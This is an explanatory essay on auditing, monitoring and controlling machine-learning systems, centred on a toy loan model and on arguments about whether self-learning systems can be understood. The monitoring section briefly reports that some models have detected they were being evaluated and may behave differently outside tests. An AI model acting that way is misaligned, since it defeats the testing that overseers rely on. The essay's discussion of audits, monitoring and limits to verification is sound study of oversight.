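# Auditing and controlling machine-learning systems from development to deployment, and whether self-learning systems can be understood in use

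## Learning systems, their lifecycle, and the ways they change after release

A machine-learning system is software that works from patterns a computer has extracted from data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use them to decide on loans, hospitals use them to read scans, and many people use them as chat assistants. Auditing and controlling these systems means checking what they do, and keeping the power to correct or stop them, from the start of design until the owner switches them off. Systems that keep learning after release raise a particular difficulty, because one that an examiner tested in March may have changed by the time it decides cases in June. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can fairly be held responsible for such a machine, since nobody can foresee what it will do. Whether he was right depends a good deal on what "keeps learning" and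 "understand" mean, and people use both loosely.

### One loan model, from purpose to retirement

Suppose a bank wants to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. A very small model might use two facts: $d$, the share of the applicant's income that goes on debt, and $m$, the number of payments missed in the past two years. It computes

$$z = -3 + 4d + 0.8m, \qquad \text{chance of default} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

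The second formula converts $z$ to a number between 0 and 1. The numbers −3, 4 and 0.8 are the model's *parameters*. A program, rather than anyone at the bank, set them during *training*. It compared the model's estimates with the outcomes of thousands of old loans and adjusted the parameters until the estimates fitted those outcomes about as well as they could. In *use*, the bank enters a new applicant's facts and the model calculates her chance of default. Someone who spends a quarter of her income on debt and has missed no payments gets $z = -2$, a 12% chance of default, so she gets her loan if the bank lends to anyone below 15%. This calculation doesn't change the parameters. Real models have far more parameters (billions, in a large language model), but the division between training and use is the same.

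*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, advises banks to state a model's purpose clearly before gathering data, because the purpose determines which data, methods and tests are suitable. A model for setting interest rates needs accurate probabilities, while a model for picking the hundred safest applicants only needs to rank them correctly. The developers then gather old applications and their outcomes, train the model, and test it on loans that were not used in training, preferably from a later period. Independent experts with enough standing to force changes challenge the design and results, normally before release. Once the model is in use, staff compare its predictions with actual repayments and adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it when the two diverge. Such updates require further work on data and testing. The regulators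 state that they will not criticise a bank for departing from this advice.

A model's records may still be needed after its retirement, the last stage of the lifecycle. A thirty-year mortgage lasts longer than the model used to approve it, so the bank has reason to keep the records and a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the parameters, long after it has stopped using the model. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) condenses the lifecycle into four stages: formalising the task, managing the data, managing the model, and deployment. It attaches documents, owners and go/no-go decisions to these stages, so that an auditor knows what to ask for and whom to ask.

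### How behaviour changes after release

| Route | Example from lending | Do the parameters change? | Self-learning in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world drifts around a frozen model | A recession makes applicants with the same file riskier | No | No |
| The developer retrains and replaces the model | Each January the bank fits a new model to recent loans | Yes, at a release | No |
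| The model learns continuously from use | Each night's payments, made or missed, adjust the parameters | Yes, during use | Yes |
| Memory or instructions change around a frozen model | A loan assistant saves notes on customers, or staff rewrite its instructions | No | Saved notes, arguably; rewritten instructions, no |
| Users adapt to the system | Applicants pay off a credit card the week before they apply | No | No |

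The strict sense comes from EU law. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) uses "adaptiveness" to mean self-learning capabilities that let a system's behaviour change while in use, so that the same input may later give a different result. A system can count as AI without such capabilities. A *frozen model*, whose parameters stay fixed between releases, has none of its own.

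A frozen model's performance can still change over time. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used 1.35 million loans to compare a model frozen at the end of 2009 with one retrained every year on the previous three years of loans. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer; random guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over 2010 to 2018, the frozen model scored 0.608 and the retrained one 0.661. Drift probably does not explain the whole gap, because the frozen model was trained only on loans from mid-2007 to 2009, a poor sample of ordinary times. Still, its ranking of borrowers got gradually worse after 2012.

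A model can also keep ranking people well while its probabilities become wrong. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) examines this failure, which can lead a bank that monitors only the ranking to misprice its loans without noticing. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, found inaccurate probabilities using records from Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company. Their model of 2006 mortgages put the default risk of borrowers with credit scores below 706 at 2.4% in 2010, but the actual rate was 2.77%. Defaults in that group had fallen from 6.36% to 2.77% after banks stopped lending to the riskiest applicants following the 2008 crisis. In the raw figures, this fall hid the fact that the remaining borrowers were a worse risk than the old model implied.

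Retraining is the usual remedy, but it can change decisions in ways that users cannot explain. If new data raise the toy model's weight on debt from 4 to 6, the applicant who scored 12% now scores 18%, and the bank refuses her although nothing about her has changed. The reason is easy to find in a model with three parameters, but a loan officer usually cannot find it in a large one. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term *update opacity* for expert users' inability to say why a new version gives a different output from the old one on the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, extend the idea to changes that leave the parameters alone, such as a new data pipeline, a redesigned screen or a different threshold. For example, if the bank keeps the original model but cuts its limit from 15% to 10%, the applicant who scored 12%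 is refused.

Developers can also make a lighter change, recalibration, which keeps the model's ranking and only re-maps its scores onto recent default rates. When Rahman and Tabassum did this every year, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates shrank from 0.035 to 0.026, but reliability varied more from year to year than it did with no updates, perhaps because they were fitting each correction to that year's noise. They also tried intervening only when measured drift passed a threshold. Under that policy, they retrained the model once in nine years and recalibrated it twice, and it kept an AUC of 0.641. However, they chose the thresholds using the same nine years of data, so a bank that had to choose them in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

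Hatherley describes continuous updating as routinely feeding new data back into the model, rather than changing it only after a fault. This is self-learning in the strict sense, although it is hard to separate clearly from frequent replacement. The makers of the code editor Cursor, for example, retrain a model on live use and release new versions within hours. Continuous learning suits lending badly because a default can take years to happen, and a lender that wanted to update sooner would have to learn from early signs such as late payments. Copies of a self-learning system can also become different from one another. In Hatherley's example, two hospitals use copies of a diagnostic system that each learn from local patients, so a doctor who works at both gets different diagnoses for the same symptoms.

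Language models can change in a way that the loan formula cannot. They compute their answers from all the text in front of them, including operator instructions that the user may never see. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that those instructions may be all that prevents a model from producing an unacceptable output, so changing them can remove the restraint. A bank could change how its assistant explains refusals within an hour, without altering any parameters. Notes that the assistant saves from earlier conversations have a similar effect, but no employee decides what goes into them. The Commission's definition of self-learning depends on the system's behaviour, not its parameters, so on a plain reading, a system that builds up a memory through use is self-learning even if the underlying model is frozen.

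A released system can also change the people it makes decisions about. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, introduced the term and starts with a bank that judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their survey of later work, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues add a problem they consider harder to fix, in which applicants rearrange their finances to suit the score and the patterns in the old data stop holding.

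Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ the population of applicants and outcomes that the bank meets once it uses them. The bank first fits $\theta$ to old data. Releasing the model produces $D(\theta)$, and retraining on $D(\theta)$ gives new parameters that shift the population again. If the model's errors and the population's response are both smooth enough, the cycle settles at a *stable* point, where retraining changes nothing. The stable model may not be the best one, because another $\theta$ might do better on the population it would produce. Finding the best $\theta$ is much harder, since the bank would have to know how people respond to models it has never released.

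### Audit, monitoring, control and access

An *audit* is a bounded examination of a system and its records against stated criteria. Benbouzid and colleagues divide it into planning, fieldwork and reporting, and note that insiders or a third party can do it. Third-party audits are more trusted but cost more, while internal audits push developers to write things down. According to the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators, a bank's internal auditors generally check whether the people responsible for testing a loan model did so properly, rather than testing it again themselves.

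*Monitoring* is repeated or continuous measurement of a system in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, sorts monitoring by what people measure: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with the system, how vulnerable it is to attack, whether it complies with the law, and what wider effects it has. The report gives several reasons why testing before release is not enough. Those tests mostly take place in controlled settings, many AI systems give varying outputs to the same input, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently outside tests.

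*Control* is the ability to limit, correct, stop or reverse what a system does. A warning on the bank's dashboard does not stop any loans by itself, so the bank has control only if a person or software can act on the warning. Manheim and Homewood use the word more narrowly, for operational measures before or during use, and call review after the event "oversight". On their definitions, oversight can detect a fault or assign blame for it, but preventing a fault always requires some control as well.

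All of these depend on access. With *black-box access*, an examiner can only send inputs and see outputs. For example, she might submit two applications that differ only in postcode and compare the scores. With *white-box access*, she can inspect the parameters and the model's internal activity, and in the toy model she could see at once that postcode plays no part. Benbouzid and colleagues contrast disclosed information, such as documents, whose accuracy the auditor has to take on trust, with experiments that the auditor runs on the system herself. Even the owner may lack full access. The US regulators warn that a bank which buys its model may never receive the code, the data or the method behind it.

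### Predicting, explaining and verifying

Understanding a system can mean being able to predict what it will do, explain why it did something, or verify that it stays within a limit. A person can do any one of these without being able to do the others.

People can predict a model's decisions without being able to explain them. An experienced loan officer who has watched a model decide a thousand cases may guess the next decision nearly every time and have no idea what drives it. Anyone who holds a checkpoint of a frozen model like the bank's can predict its output for any applicant exactly by running it, but that doesn't explain the output either. Some philosophers think a good record is enough to justify relying on a model. Hatherley objects that in many high-stakes settings nobody has settled whether the machine or the human expert has the better record.

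A company can explain a change in its model's behaviour that the market did not predict, but the explanation helps only those who understand it. According to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025), the online lender Upstart's conversion rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in one quarter, and it made 2.9 billion dollars of loans where analysts had expected 3.3 billion. Its chief technology officer explained afterwards that the model had picked up signs of economic stress and tightened lending, and attributed part of the swing to the model's design and to "sampling variance". The chief executive said that the model had been "overreacting". An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found the explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market.

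Verification doesn't require an auditor to predict or explain the model's scores. If the bank wraps its model in a few lines of ordinary code that block any loan above 50,000 dollars, an auditor who reads those lines and checks that no loan can bypass them knows that the limit holds whatever the model computes. Manheim and Homewood describe this as a simple expedient in narrow domains, provided that somebody can write down in advance every situation in which the limit has to apply. A cap on loan size easily meets that condition, but a guarantee that no more than 5% of borrowers will default does not, because defaults depend on the economy as well as the software. The bank can only keep measuring the default rate.

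Continuous learning interferes most with prediction. Running last night's checkpoint shows what last night's model would do, but the bank's system may behave differently after the next update. A sound explanation of an old refusal remains true of that refusal, but it may not apply to the next one. The cap on loan size still holds after every update, provided that the learning process cannot change the code that enforces it.

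## The view that a system that keeps learning cannot be understood

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias based his argument on the ordinary idea that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With most machines, the operating instructions determine who that person is. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect a candle to explode in normal use.

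Learning machines upset this arrangement, on his argument, in seven steps:

1. A neural network holds no readable list of what it knows. In older rule-based programs, a programmer can look up a stored fact and correct it. A network spreads what it has learned over a large table of numerical weights, so people can only infer its contents by feeding in test cases and watching the output.
2. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score, removes the line between training and use. The system has to try things out in the place where it works, and some of those trials will be mistakes.
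3. Nobody can fully check what such a system has stored, even indirectly, "because it always changes".
4. The maker can therefore neither predict nor control what the machine will do in a given situation. The operator often can't either, because the machine has more information or acts too fast.
5. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not sufficiently control.
6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
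7. So there is a growing class of harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. This is the *responsibility gap*.

The claim that weights are unreadable applies to frozen networks as much as to learning ones, and researchers now have partial methods for reading networks. The claim that constant change makes a system impossible to check is specific to self-learning systems.

### The adaptive lift

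One of Matthias's examples is an office tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts. Software decides where idle lifts wait, and it adjusts its own parameters to shorten waiting times. Suppose a conference takes over floor 34 for a week. Calls from that floor increase, and the software starts to leave idle lifts there because this shortens the average wait. When the conference ends, the policy no longer works well, and the software has to unlearn it in the same way, by trying other arrangements and scoring the results. Some passengers wait longer in the meantime. Mathematicians may be able to prove that the software will eventually reach the best average waiting time, but such a proof would not rule out poor decisions along the way.

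Suppose the lifts leave an executive on floor 34 for half an hour. She misses a meeting and her company loses a lot of money. The building's manager gave no command that caused the delay, and the programmers chose a suitable algorithm and implemented it correctly. The manufacturer can say that it could not have foreseen this failure because the parameters had changed since delivery. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be to blame for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats that as a different question. It seems closer to the main question than he allows, since the manufacturer controls the decision to sell a machine that learns by making mistakes.

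He also argues that a good record would not settle who is responsible for an error, because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best possible performance, errors are still possible. He is right that an average cannot predict the bad half-hour. But a manufacturer that knows its error rate can foresee that somebody will be stranded somewhere, and it can plan and insure for that. A more serious weakness of the record for learning systems is that the 97% describes how the lifts behaved when they were measured, and their parameters have since changed.

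Engineers can still check a system that keeps changing if the manufacturer saves a checkpoint every night. After the complaint, they could load that day's parameters and replay the day's calls to reproduce the decision, provided that they had logged the calls and any random numbers the software used. By changing one call at a time, they could find which ones affected the decision. This would partly explain the decision after the event, but it would not let them predict later ones. If a full test takes three days and the software updates every night, the results apply to a version that is already three updates old.

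The manufacturer could also add a fixed rule, like the bank's cap on loan size, that sends the nearest working lift to any call older than five minutes. Matthias argues that simple, verifiable programs cannot handle tasks like lift control. He may be right about running sixteen lifts efficiently, but a simple program can still limit what a complicated one does.

### Update opacity, and notices above a threshold

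Later writers have mostly made narrower claims. Hatherley's update opacity is a problem for the people who work with a system, whether or not its maker understands it. A doctor who gets different diagnoses for two matching patients, one before an update and one after, can't simply trust the newer diagnosis, because adding training data sometimes lowers a model's accuracy. Even presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Besides weighing her own judgement against the system's output, the doctor now has to weigh that output against what the system produced before the update.

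This can reduce accuracy. People who use a system regularly learn when to rely on it. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that updates disrupted this sense of when to rely on the system and caused a sharp drop in the accuracy of people and machine working together. Accuracy then recovered as the users adjusted. So people can relearn a changed system, at least if it then stays the same for long enough, but they may not have time to do so if it updates every night.

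Hatherley discusses three remedies: explanations that contrast the old answer with the new one, reports that developers keep up to date throughout a model's life, and updates designed to preserve the behaviour users depend on. He finds risks or serious limitations in all of them. Ferrario and Hatherley are more hopeful in a later paper. They accept that telling users about every change would overwhelm them with notices, and ask instead which changes matter enough to announce.

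Their method begins with a list of measurements that define correct functioning, such as accuracy or the rate of false alarms. The provider takes these measurements after each update and collects them in a vector $\mathbf{m}(t)$. It also divides the possible results into a few levels. If an update moves the system to another level, the provider has to consider a remedy such as reassessment or a return to the old version. If the level stays the same, the provider compares the new measurements with those taken at the original release, $t_0$, and notifies users when

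$$\Delta\big(\mathbf{m}(t_0), \mathbf{m}(t_i)\big) > \epsilon.$$

Here $\Delta$ is a measure of difference, for instance the sum of the absolute changes, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold chosen for the setting. Suppose the threshold is 0.05, and a hospital system at release has an accuracy of 0.91 and recommends 30% of patients over 75 for transfer to a specialist centre. If an update moves these figures to 0.92 and 32%, the difference is 0.03 and the doctors get no notice. If the next update moves them to 0.92 and 37%, the difference from release is 0.08 and the doctors get a notice.

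Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the idea with an invented case from emergency stroke care. A firmware upgrade changes the images from a hospital's scanners, so the provider retrains its model on newer cases. Overall performance improves slightly, but the model now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know this relies on the system's advice not to transfer a patient, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system was installed, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. This is a mundane responsibility gap that a short banner on the triage screen might have closed.

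The rule catches only changes in what the provider measures, so a provider that tracked only overall accuracy would miss the shift among elderly patients. Because the rule compares each version with the original release, it can also miss a large change from one version to the next. If one update lowers the transfer rate from 30% to 26% and the next raises it to 34%, each version is within 0.05 of the original, but doctors get no warning of the 0.08 change between them. Comparing each version with the previous one as well would fix this. The rule is also untested, and Ferrario and Hatherley call for trials of how different kinds of notice affect people's use of a system.

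Doctors learn from this kind of notice what has changed and, in broad terms, the reason, such as a response to new scanners. It doesn't show how the network produced the new answer. Ferrario and Hatherley can count this as success because they take "saying why" to mean understanding a change well enough to act on it. That standard is probably right for a doctor with minutes to decide, but an investigator looking into a death may need a fuller explanation.

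### What assessors can certify

Certificates also depend on stability, because they cover a system for months or years. In *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) asked how assessors cope when the system changes. They held 25 interviews with 26 experts: fourteen technical specialists from industry, eight researchers and four assessors. The interviews ran from August to November 2022, before chat assistants came into wide use, so the answers mostly concern an older generation of systems.

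The experts described three causes of change. Some changes happen by accident, for example when a camera is replaced or customers change their habits. Others come from updates, when developers retrain a model or extend it to a new region. The rest happen by design, because the system learns in use. Accidental changes can be large. Brecker and colleagues cite the grocery delivery company Instacart, whose model's accuracy in suggesting replacements for out-of-stock products fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed what people bought.

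Brecker and colleagues drew eight implications for assessment from the interviews. Three concern the examination itself, in which assessors struggle to tell wanted changes from unwanted ones, to anticipate events outside the system, and to work out what a system has learned since the last check. Three more limit what a certificate can guarantee. Rare cases may appear only after release, new data can bring back a human bias that the developers had removed, and a result from one region may not hold in another. One interviewee described a health model that used people's steps to detect illness and did well in tests. In use, it failed on a patient whose rare illness changed how they moved, and the developers at first suspected a faulty sensor.

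The remaining two concern how long a certificate should last. Data protection certificates under EU law can run for three years if the system doesn't change substantially. Brecker and colleagues advise against a fixed term for AI, because a change in the outside world can invalidate a result even if the system stays the same. They recommend that assessors set the period for each system and keep monitoring its inputs and surroundings. Assessors would have to repeat their work continually for self-learning systems, and the interviewees said that a round of learning very often requires reassessing the whole system. Many organisations avoid continuous learning for this reason. One consultant said they could only hope that guarantees would hold over time.

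These interviews are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but they don't measure how often certificates fail, and only four of the experts were assessors. The interviews give limited support to the view that self-learning systems are a special case. Brecker and colleagues complain that regulators keep learning systems off the market but allow static ones on as safe, even though the world changes around them. They want better assessment methods rather than a ban on learning. They expect self-learning to make assessment results more reliable in most cases, since a system that adapts should perform better, but interviews cannot establish that.

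### The appeal to computability theory

The difficulties so far are practical, but a more ambitious argument is that checking is mathematically impossible. It goes back to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends only on what a program computes and not on how its code is written. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind. One example is "never approves a loan above 50,000 dollars".

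Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They asked whether a checker could examine any program and its input and say whether running it would harm people. In the 2016 preprint of the paper, their proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that such a checker exists.
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
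3. The new program causes harm if $T$ finishes, and causes none if $T$ runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether $T$ finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It rules out a single checker that gives a correct answer for every possible program. Nobody who audits a lift or a loan model needs such a checker, because an auditor has only one program to check. She can prove that the bank's cap on loan size holds in that program, even though no procedure could do the same for all lending programs.

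Strictly speaking, a yes-or-no question about a single program cannot be undecidable, because either a procedure that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the correct answer. Knowing which one does takes a proof about the program, and such a proof isn't always available. For example, one can write a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but nobody can prove this from those axioms. Whether a given program can be checked therefore depends on the program.

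An example from the preprint illustrates the difference. A *busy beaver* is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all very simple programs of a given size. A theorem rules out any general method for identifying busy beavers, but some individual cases can still be solved. When the preprint appeared, researchers had a record holder for programs with five internal states, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, but had not ruled out about forty others. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved the remaining cases and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof.

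The proof also depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment: a control must stop a program when it would do harm and allow it otherwise. The proof doesn't rule out a more cautious control that blocks everything it fails to prove safe, though this would stop some harmless programs too. They acknowledge that engineers already verify restricted kinds of program, for instance in train scheduling, but reply that a superintelligence would be too general for such methods because it would take the state of the world as its input. That may be right, but the argument concerns superintelligence and has little bearing on a lift.

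Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made a similar point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which argues that the theorem does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can decide, for every possible AI model, whether its outputs meet a given standard. They conclude that developers should build models from operations already proved to meet the standard and ensure that each model always stops after a finite number of steps. This would avoid the theorem, although training today's large networks does not produce any such proof.

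A trained network is also much more limited than an arbitrary program. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) defines the basic question as whether any allowed input to a network leads to an output in a given set. A bank might ask whether its network ever refuses an applicant with little debt and no missed payments. Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any fixed pattern of which units pass numbers on and which give zero, the network reduces to a linear formula. If linear inequalities also describe the sets of inputs and outputs, a standard method called linear programming answers the question for that pattern. A network with $n$ units has at most $2^n$ patterns, so an examiner who tries them all is certain to finish.

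She may not finish checking the patterns in her lifetime. Three units give 8 patterns, but a hundred give about $10^{30}$. Better algorithms skip most of them. The developers of these algorithms compare them in a competition every year, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). A method that is fast on every network probably doesn't exist. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows a fast general method, even when the only weights allowed are zero, one positive value and one negative value.

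The arithmetic also matters. Real computers use numbers of limited length, so a network with inputs of fixed size has only finitely many possible inputs. The question therefore remains decidable, although the worst cases appear to be even harder. For idealised networks that use smooth functions and exact real numbers, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) links decidability to an open problem in mathematical logic.

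None of this is specific to systems that keep learning. Rice's theorem applies equally to payroll software that does not learn. Each nightly update of a self-learning network produces another finite network, which an examiner could in principle check like the last one, so learning adds only the work of repeating the check.

### Who answers for the harm

Matthias's conclusion is about responsibility, so it also depends on what responsibility requires. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that he ran several things together. They distinguish four forms of responsibility, and AI can open a gap in each:

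| Form | What it involves | How AI can open a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blame for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | Nobody could have predicted or prevented a particular crash |
| Moral accountability | A person's duty to explain her reasons to others | A doctor cannot explain a diagnosis to her patient |
| Public accountability | A public body's duty to explain its actions to the public | An agency relies on a contractor's software that outsiders cannot examine |
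| Active responsibility | A duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals | Engineers consider only the technical benefits of their product |

Under this division, Matthias's argument concerns only culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call his position "fatalism" because it treats the gap as new and impossible to close. They reply that learning machines did not create the gap. In a large company or government department, so many people contribute to a decision that sometimes none is to blame for the result. In the lift case, perhaps nobody is culpable for the executive's half-hour wait, but the building's manager can still explain why she chose a learning system, and the manufacturer still had a duty to consider very long waits before selling the system.

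Other philosophers accept that the gap exists but deny that it matters much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI with bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. It could accept the same of AI if AI reduced both the overall risk and the risk to each person, and if engineers kept failures as rare as feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an answer to the main question, which is what counts as reasonable care with AI. The objection is weaker for a lift, where engineers could agree on a maximum wait, than for a general-purpose assistant whose uses nobody can list. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci only outline their own proposal, which is to design machines and organisations together so that both respond to human reasons and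 the people involved can exercise control.

The law can compensate victims without settling any of this, because product liability does not require fault. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This comes close to directly denying the responsibility gap, since Matthias treats moral responsibility and legal liability together and concludes that a machine's unpredictability rules out both. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states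 have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date.

Manufacturers keep one defence that resembles Matthias's argument. Lerch (2023), in *All Agents Created Equal?*, examined the Commission's proposal for the directive and described one exemption as central. It covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is what science and technology made discoverable, not what a particular manufacturer foresaw. A lift manufacturer might claim that no one could have discovered what its software would learn, but engineers have long known that systems learning by trial and error make errors. Lerch also points out that a manufacturer may keep control of a product after sale through a network connection. That makes it harder for the company to argue that the product changed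 beyond its control.

The directive does not cover some losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child. The directive would cover the child's injury if a court found the robot defective. It would not cover the executive's lost business in another of his examples, or a loan that a bank wrongly refused. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed a member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left and the case for new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that lawmakers were split over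 bringing such rules back.

### Which sense of "understand" each argument attacks

Matthias mainly argues that self-learning systems cannot be predicted, and he is largely right, because the maker of a self-learning lift cannot say what it will do in a particular situation next month. He also argues that they cannot be explained because their weights are unreadable, but this applies to frozen networks too. Update opacity is a narrower problem, in which users lack an explanation for a difference between two versions of a system. The experts whom Brecker and colleagues interviewed question how long a verification stays valid. Rice's theorem and the containment proof are arguments against verification by a universal checker, and the results on finite networks show that checking even one network can take too much computation. None of these arguments rules out an auditor verifying a simple limit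 in code that the learning process cannot change.

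## The view that records and tests at every stage are enough

Supporters of auditing reply to Matthias that society already relies on many things it cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They could do so because it worked and they knew its common side effects. An airline cannot see what goes on in a pilot's head, so it relies on her licence, medical examinations and regular simulator tests. If she crashes, investigators have the flight recorder. On this view, a bank that uses a learning system should likewise record how people built and changed it, test what it does, and hold its makers responsible for the results.

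A self-learning system is more like a pilot than like aspirin, because aspirin stays the same from year to year. A pilot learns, forgets and ages, which is one reason airlines keep testing her. But her abilities rarely change much overnight, while a nightly update could change a model a great deal.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, make this case to regulators. They classify systems by whether their outputs are reliable and whether anyone can explain them. They would let a hospital use a diagnostic network that is "valid-opaque", meaning reliable but unexplained, because making it explainable may reduce its accuracy and take time and money. They also argue that a bad explanation can be worse than none, since people may trust wrong advice more when it comes with a reason. However, they warn against using validation as an excuse for opacity, and want developers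 to provide explanations wherever the burden is reasonable. Their article presents no new data and leaves open how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing source code is often unnecessary for accountability and never enough for it. A learning system's code shows how it learns, not the rule it has learned. An applicant who could read the rule still would not know whether the bank had applied it to her. The paper proposes a standard of *procedural regularity*, under which a decision-maker can show that it applied the same announced rules to everyone. To meet it, the bank must fix and record its policy before it knows who will apply, and be able to reproduce each decision from the policy and the applicant's data. If chance plays a part, nobody with an interest in the outcome may control the random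 numbers.

The bank can prove much of this while keeping its model secret. Before taking applications, it publishes a *cryptographic commitment*, a short code computed from the model file. The code reveals nothing useful about the model, but the bank cannot later produce a different file that matches it. The bank can then use a *zero-knowledge proof* to convince an applicant that the committed model produced her result, without revealing the model. Kroll and colleagues concede that these methods can be inefficient for some uses.

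Continuous learning makes this standard harder to meet. If the model updates every night, Monday's and Tuesday's applicants face different rules. Kroll and colleagues note that any disclosure about a system that learns after every decision is immediately out of date. The bank could prove which rule it applied to each applicant by committing to each night's checkpoint and to the learning procedure. But it could claim to have treated everyone alike only in the limited sense that one procedure produced all the rules.

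In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) borrow from administrative law, which has long been used to review human decisions. They propose keeping records of each technical and organisational step, from before the decision to after it. An explanation of a loan score cannot show that the bank bought the wrong model or that staff ignored its warnings.

### An internal audit in five stages

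Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an audit that a company can carry out on its own product before release (*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, 2020). They drew on aerospace, medical devices and finance, and illustrated the method with two invented products: a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and a tool that screens families for the risk of child abuse.

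1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. A bad photo booth mostly annoys people, while a bad screening tool could leave a child in danger or break up a family.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who built each part and interview those people. They also start a *failure modes and effects analysis*, a list of the ways in which the product could fail and what would follow. For the booth, the list includes autistic customers whose smiles the model may not recognise.
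3. **Collecting artefacts.** They check that the necessary documents exist. These include a *model card*, which describes a model's intended uses and performance, and a *datasheet*, which describes how people collected the data. The booth's datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the product fail, using the list from the mapping stage, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
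5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The booth can go ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with the smile trigger switched off unless the customer chooses it. The company may delay or cancel the screening tool.

All the documents go into a *design history file*, an idea from the medical device industry, where manufacturers have to document every stage of development. Because both products are invented, the paper can show how such an audit would run but not how many faults it would catch. It also leaves open the hard question of how similar error rates must be across groups before a product is acceptable.

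Raji and colleagues cite commercial aviation, which has about one accident per two million flights, to show what auditable processes can achieve. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to machine learning, because aircraft engineers can trace a requirement through the design to the part that meets it, and Raji and colleagues admit that this is difficult with a model's weights. Aviation therefore relies a good deal on explanation as well as on records and tests.

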